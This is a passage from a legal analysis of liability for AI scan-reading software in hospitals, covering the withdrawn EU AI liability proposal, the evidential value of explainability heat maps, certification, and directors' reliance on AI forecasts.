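2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the failure, caused the damage.

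The court would then presume the link between the fault and the output. For a hospital or other user of a high-risk system, the relevant faults were failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, failing to suspend it when necessary, and feeding it unsuitable data. The presumption would not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would apply only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

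If the hospital had let the system clear scans by itself and had used a scanner that the instructions ruled out, the proposal would have let the patient obtain the instructions and the logs and prove the breach. The court would then have presumed that the wrong scanner caused the wrong rating. Without that presumption, she could have shown this only by reconstructing how the system would have rated a scan from a permitted scanner. Wendland calls this kind of proof impossible in practice, so the proposal would have helped her substantially.

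The presumption fitted much less well if the hospital's mistake was to leave out the radiologist. That mistake didn't influence the rating, which would have been just as wrong if a radiologist had been involved. The patient would still have had to prove that earlier treatment would have helped, because the presumption covered only the link between the hospital's mistake and the system's output. The proposal also covered only claims outside contract, so she would have had to sue in tort to benefit.

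In the original MRI case, where a radiologist signed the report, the patient probably wouldn't have benefited from the proposal. According to recital 15, there was no need to cover damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to establish than without AI. That is plausible if the tumour was plainly visible, but less so if the hospital had given its radiologists half a minute per scan because it trusted the software, since the software then influenced what they looked at.

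Critics called the proposal either too weak or unnecessary. Hacker considered the Commission's approach half-hearted, and in a 2024 study for the Parliament he recommended a regulation that would cover software in general. A directive that relied on each country's idea of fault, and allowed more generous national rules, could not produce uniform law. The presumption also required fault, so it would do little for a patient who couldn't prove it. Industry associations thought the reform of product liability had made the proposal unnecessary, and they worried about disclosure and litigation. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted the opinion of the Parliament's internal market committee, considered it premature. The argument that the proposal was unnecessary is weak for hospitals, since product liability seldom applies to them.

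On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to try another approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the Parliament's legal affairs committee and had drafted the 2020 resolution, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty to benefit large technology companies. Industry associations welcomed the decision.

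In April 2025 consumer and civil society organisations asked the Commission to start work on new rules. A few months later, Andrea Bertolini, in a study for the legal affairs committee, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator for the victim to sue. An EU law of this kind could cover the hospital, and so could a national one, because the revised Product Liability Directive allows liability on grounds other than a defect. For the patient, much would again depend on whether the legislature considered scan-reading software dangerous enough to include.

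## Explanation and certification as ways to prevent damage

In his interview with the Universität Graz, Wendland gives explainable AI in medical imaging as an example of a preventive method. The software marks the parts of an MRI scan that most influenced its diagnosis. A radiologist who sees that the software relied mainly on a patch of healthy tissue can ignore the diagnosis before it causes harm. If the hospital saves the marking, it might also help a court later, provided it really shows what the software relied on.

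### How accurate the markings are

Most markings come from a separate method that developers apply to the finished model. One such method, occlusion, blurs a small window of the image, measures how far the model's cancer score falls, and repeats this across the whole image. This produces a heat map that is brightest where blurring lowered the score most. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, computes the map from the model's internal signals without altering the image. Polzer, Thalmann and Wendland write in their 2023 chapter that medical software can mark the relevant areas of an X-ray or MRI scan "without difficulty" (*ohne weiteres*). Heat maps are indeed easy to produce, but recent studies have found that they are often wrong.

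Heat maps are hard to test because normally nobody knows which parts of an image the model used. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem using about 45,000 brain MRI scans. They trained models to predict measurements that depended on a single known region. The models failed on scans with that region removed, so an accurate heat map would mark only that region. Grad-CAM often missed it, and layer-wise relevance propagation, another popular method, marked many unrelated regions. SmoothGrad, a simpler method, was consistently accurate. The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, so a method's accuracy on photographs doesn't predict its accuracy on scans.

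A saliency map can also miss a tumour because the model relied little on it. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined 1,345 mammogram images of known cancers. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58 per cent of images of non-dense breasts, but in only 44 per cent of images of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. About half of this gap arose because the two groups had different kinds of cancer and images. But when Jaheen digitally replaced the cancer with surrounding tissue, the models' scores also fell less in dense breasts. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the model relied little on it.

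Even the tests of these methods are open to dispute. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports tests that removed parts of breast MRI scans, starting with those a method rated most important, and measured how quickly a model lost confidence. No method did much better than random removal when the parts were painted black, but when the model was made to ignore them instead, the methods did better than chance and differed considerably from one another.

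### A marking as evidence

In the case of the patient whose tumour the software missed, a saved heat map would be good evidence of what was on the radiologist's screen. If the map marked the tumour, the radiologist could hardly argue that nobody would have noticed the tumour. If it marked healthy tissue elsewhere, the patient could argue that it distracted the radiologist and that the hospital should have warned its staff that this could happen. Neither point depends on whether the map shows how the model worked.

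The map is much weaker evidence of why the software rated the scan as harmless. Siegel and colleagues obtained contradictory maps from the same model and the same scans. Some suggested that in patients with multiple sclerosis the model relied more on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and others that it relied on them less. In a lawsuit, each side could pick the mapping method that supported its case. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), slightly different inputs can also produce very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same.

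A missed tumour is particularly hard to explain, because a "harmless" rating depends on the absence of anything suspicious. In an example from Poolpol and colleagues, all the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis marked the tumour on a scan that contained one. Their maps varied much more for a scan without a lesion.

A heat map is more useful for suggesting an experiment. Suppose it is brightest over a label that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. An expert can cover the label and run the same version of the software again. If the rating changes to "suspicious", the label probably caused the wrong rating, and the expert can show this without understanding the model. The expert should cover the label in several ways, since the covering itself may change the rating. Wendland's "impossible in practice" is therefore too strong for this link in the causal chain, at least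 if somebody has kept the old version. The patient would still have to prove the rest of her claim.

### The chapter on certification

Certification means that an assessor confirms that a product, or the way a company makes it, meets stated requirements. According to Polzer, Thalmann and Wendland, the established methods for conventional software are inadequate for machine learning, because a tester can't compare the system's rules with a specification when those rules are unknown. Good test results aren't enough either. They mention that a system for detecting skin cancer can learn to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. It will do well in tests as long as the test photographs have the same flaw, and reading its source code won't reveal the problem.

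The paper surveys existing proposals for certification, which assess the development process, the documentation or the trained model. It doesn't design a certificate of its own, with pass marks and a body to issue it.

Proposals about the development process try to build quality in from the start. By April 2020 there were already more than 167 sets of guidelines for trustworthy AI to draw on. A 2021 draft by the American standards institute NIST recommends looking for different kinds of bias at each stage of a system's life. It aims to find and manage bias early, without promising AI free of risk.

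The paper takes five requirements for documentation from earlier work by Königstorfer and Thalmann. The developer should describe the system's field of use, its training data and the design decisions, make the description clear to an outside expert, and weigh the benefits of documentation against the effort. Another framework it cites calls for separate performance figures for different groups of people and different instruments. In the MRI case, these would include the results by scanner type that the patient needs.

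Documentation is hardest for a system that keeps learning. In principle, the developer would have to record every intermediate version and all the data that influenced it. Wendland concedes that this soon becomes technically and economically unmanageable.

The authors' own example shows how explainable AI can help an assessor examine the trained model. A drug manufacturer installed cameras in the sterile core of a filling line, and the software had to recognise when a person intervened and classify how critical the intervention was. The testers counted right and wrong classifications. Specialists then looked at the image areas marked as having driven the decisions, to check that the software was responding to the intervention and not to something in the background. The authors conclude that this produced enough evidence to use the system in drug production. But they give no error rates and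 don't report testing whether the marked areas had really driven the decisions, so it is hard to tell how much the specialists' check added.

European regulators have since drafted similar rules for medicine factories. The draft published as *Annex 22* by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, calls for heat maps or similar methods during testing, where applicable, and a review of the features behind the decisions before anyone approves the results. It also fills gaps in the chapter by requiring the manufacturer to set the pass marks before the test, test on data not used in training, and show that the system performs at least as well as the process it replaces. For critical uses, the draft bars systems that keep learning. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency was reconsidering the draft's exclusions in mid-2026.

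### May directors rely on AI forecasts, or must they?

Suppose a retailer's directors build a warehouse because an AI system predicts rising demand, but demand collapses and the company sues them. Under the business judgement rule, their liability depends largely on whether the forecast counts as adequate information. Wendland asks in the interview whether directors may, or perhaps even must, rely on such a forecast.

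Polzer, Thalmann and Wendland leave both questions open. They think a duty to use AI could arise if AI would substantially improve the information available to the directors. Directors who do use it may have to check whether its forecasts are plausible, as the Austrian Supreme Court has required in another context. They consider explainable AI legally indispensable here, although they know of no suitable concept for strategic decisions. They also call the results of explainable AI mere "hints" that the directors have to interpret in context.

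A mathematical result casts doubt on "indispensable". In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of individual predictions from tabular data, such as a retailer's sales figures. They start with all the models that would make the same prediction and keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, where complexity is roughly how well the models in a set can fit random noise.

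Several common explanations fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex. For example, a developer might explain that a slight increase in advertising would raise predicted sales. If the model can be any smooth function, this explanation gives no information about its predictions for other inputs. The explanation becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that predictions change only gradually as inputs change, or that the explanation holds for a range of similar inputs. Directors would benefit from asking for such a guarantee.

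Florian Möslein, a company-law scholar, gives firmer answers for German law in the same volume. Directors may delegate preparatory work to AI, but they have to keep control of the process and make the final decision themselves. They can't commit to following whatever the system recommends. They must also understand the basics of the technology and adequately control its risks, for instance by having a way to switch it off.

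Möslein thinks directors have no absolute duty to use AI, because they don't have to exhaust every source of information and may weigh its cost against its benefit. But courts can review how they weigh the two, and he expects a duty to emerge as the technology becomes cheaper, more reliable and more common.

If the forecast is wrong, Möslein would hold the directors liable only for their own fault, such as careless selection or supervision of the system. He borrows the details from the German rules on algorithmic trading, which require firms to keep their systems stable, prevent misuse, understand the algorithms and document every change. On this view, directors who do the equivalent aren't liable for an individual wrong decision by the system. Möslein admits that the trading rules have a different purpose, which is to protect the financial system, and another scholar, Zetzsche, rejects his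 conclusion. Still, Möslein's standard seems more workable than the chapter's, because directors can check a system's past forecasts and its limits without a reliable explanation of each new forecast.

The hospital can't simply adopt this standard. Directors have wide discretion because they take business risks for the company that might sue them, whereas a patient hasn't agreed to let the hospital take risks with her diagnosis.

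### Wendland's later statements and clinical AI

According to the University of Graz, Wendland explains in his podcast on trust in AI why AI is most comparable to human intuition and how to set normative standards for it. He also appears in an Arqus podcast on the role of AI in decision-making, *Should artificial intelligence decide?* The comparison with intuition fits certification rather well. An experienced radiologist can't always explain why a scan looks wrong either, but a hospital trusts her because of her training and record.

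His October 2025 lecture in Graz was titled "Beyond the Sandbox". A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can try out new technology. The University of Oldenburg's announcement lists risk classification, data quality, transparency duties and the continuous operation of AI in hospitals among the lecture's topics. Germany has simulated such a sandbox with two start-ups and published a roadmap for medical AI based on the results. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026), the roadmap doesn't replace an assessment of each product, for which the provider remains responsible.

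The self-learning systems that worry Wendland most are also the hardest to certify, because they keep changing during operation. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) reports that such systems conflict with the fixed performance that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires, and that Austrian regulators were still working out how to recertify them. The trade-fair organiser MedtecLIVE's *Trust in Medical AI* describes a compromise in which the assessor approves limits in advance and any learning beyond them needs new approval.

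### What a certificate should count for in court

Neither the chapter nor Möslein settles how much weight a court should give a certificate. Möslein suggests that a supervisory board, which oversees the directors, can use external auditors' reports to check whether an AI system is suitable. By the same reasoning, a certificate could help a hospital show that it chose its software carefully. A small hospital can't test every product itself, and if courts gave certificates no weight, it would have little reason to prefer certified products.

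But a certificate shouldn't create a presumption that the hospital took due care. Under the Medical Device Regulation, as Zanon Diaz (2025) explains, a manufacturer that follows recognised European standards benefits from a presumption of conformity. That presumption concerns compliance with the regulation, whereas a civil court has to decide whether the hospital treated this patient carefully. German courts treat technical standards as a guide to the necessary care, but a defendant can't rely on a standard if they should have recognised a danger it doesn't cover.

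Suppose the certificate covers version 3 of the software on two types of scanner. If the hospital uses version 3 on one of them, the certificate is strong evidence that it chose well. The certificate is much weaker evidence if the hospital has installed version 4 or uses a different scanner, and it is no evidence at all that the radiologist looked at the scan properly. Under a presumption of due care, the patient would have to disprove an assessment whose files she has probably never seen.

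If certified software misses a patient's tumour, the manufacturer can't defend itself against a product liability claim merely by showing the certificate, because that liability doesn't depend on fault. The court may consider the certificate when it decides what safety people could expect. Breaching a mandatory safety rule can lead to a presumption that the product was defective, but the revised Product Liability Directive has no presumption that certified products are free of defects. The certificate also wouldn't help the hospital much if courts treated the software like an assistant.

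The patient might also sue the certifier. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was assessing its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, but must act if there are signs that a device doesn't comply. The German Federal Court of Justice decided in 2020 that the certifier's duties also protect patients. A certifier that culpably breaches those duties can therefore owe patients compensation, but a missed tumour alone wouldn't prove such a breach.

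If software misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, an assessor could reasonably certify it and a careful hospital could reasonably buy it. A patient whose tumour it missed might still have no claim against anyone. Certification could weaken her case, because it gives the hospital better evidence that it took care. Her best hope may be to get a court to order disclosure of the certification file, which should contain the test results and version history that she otherwise lacks.
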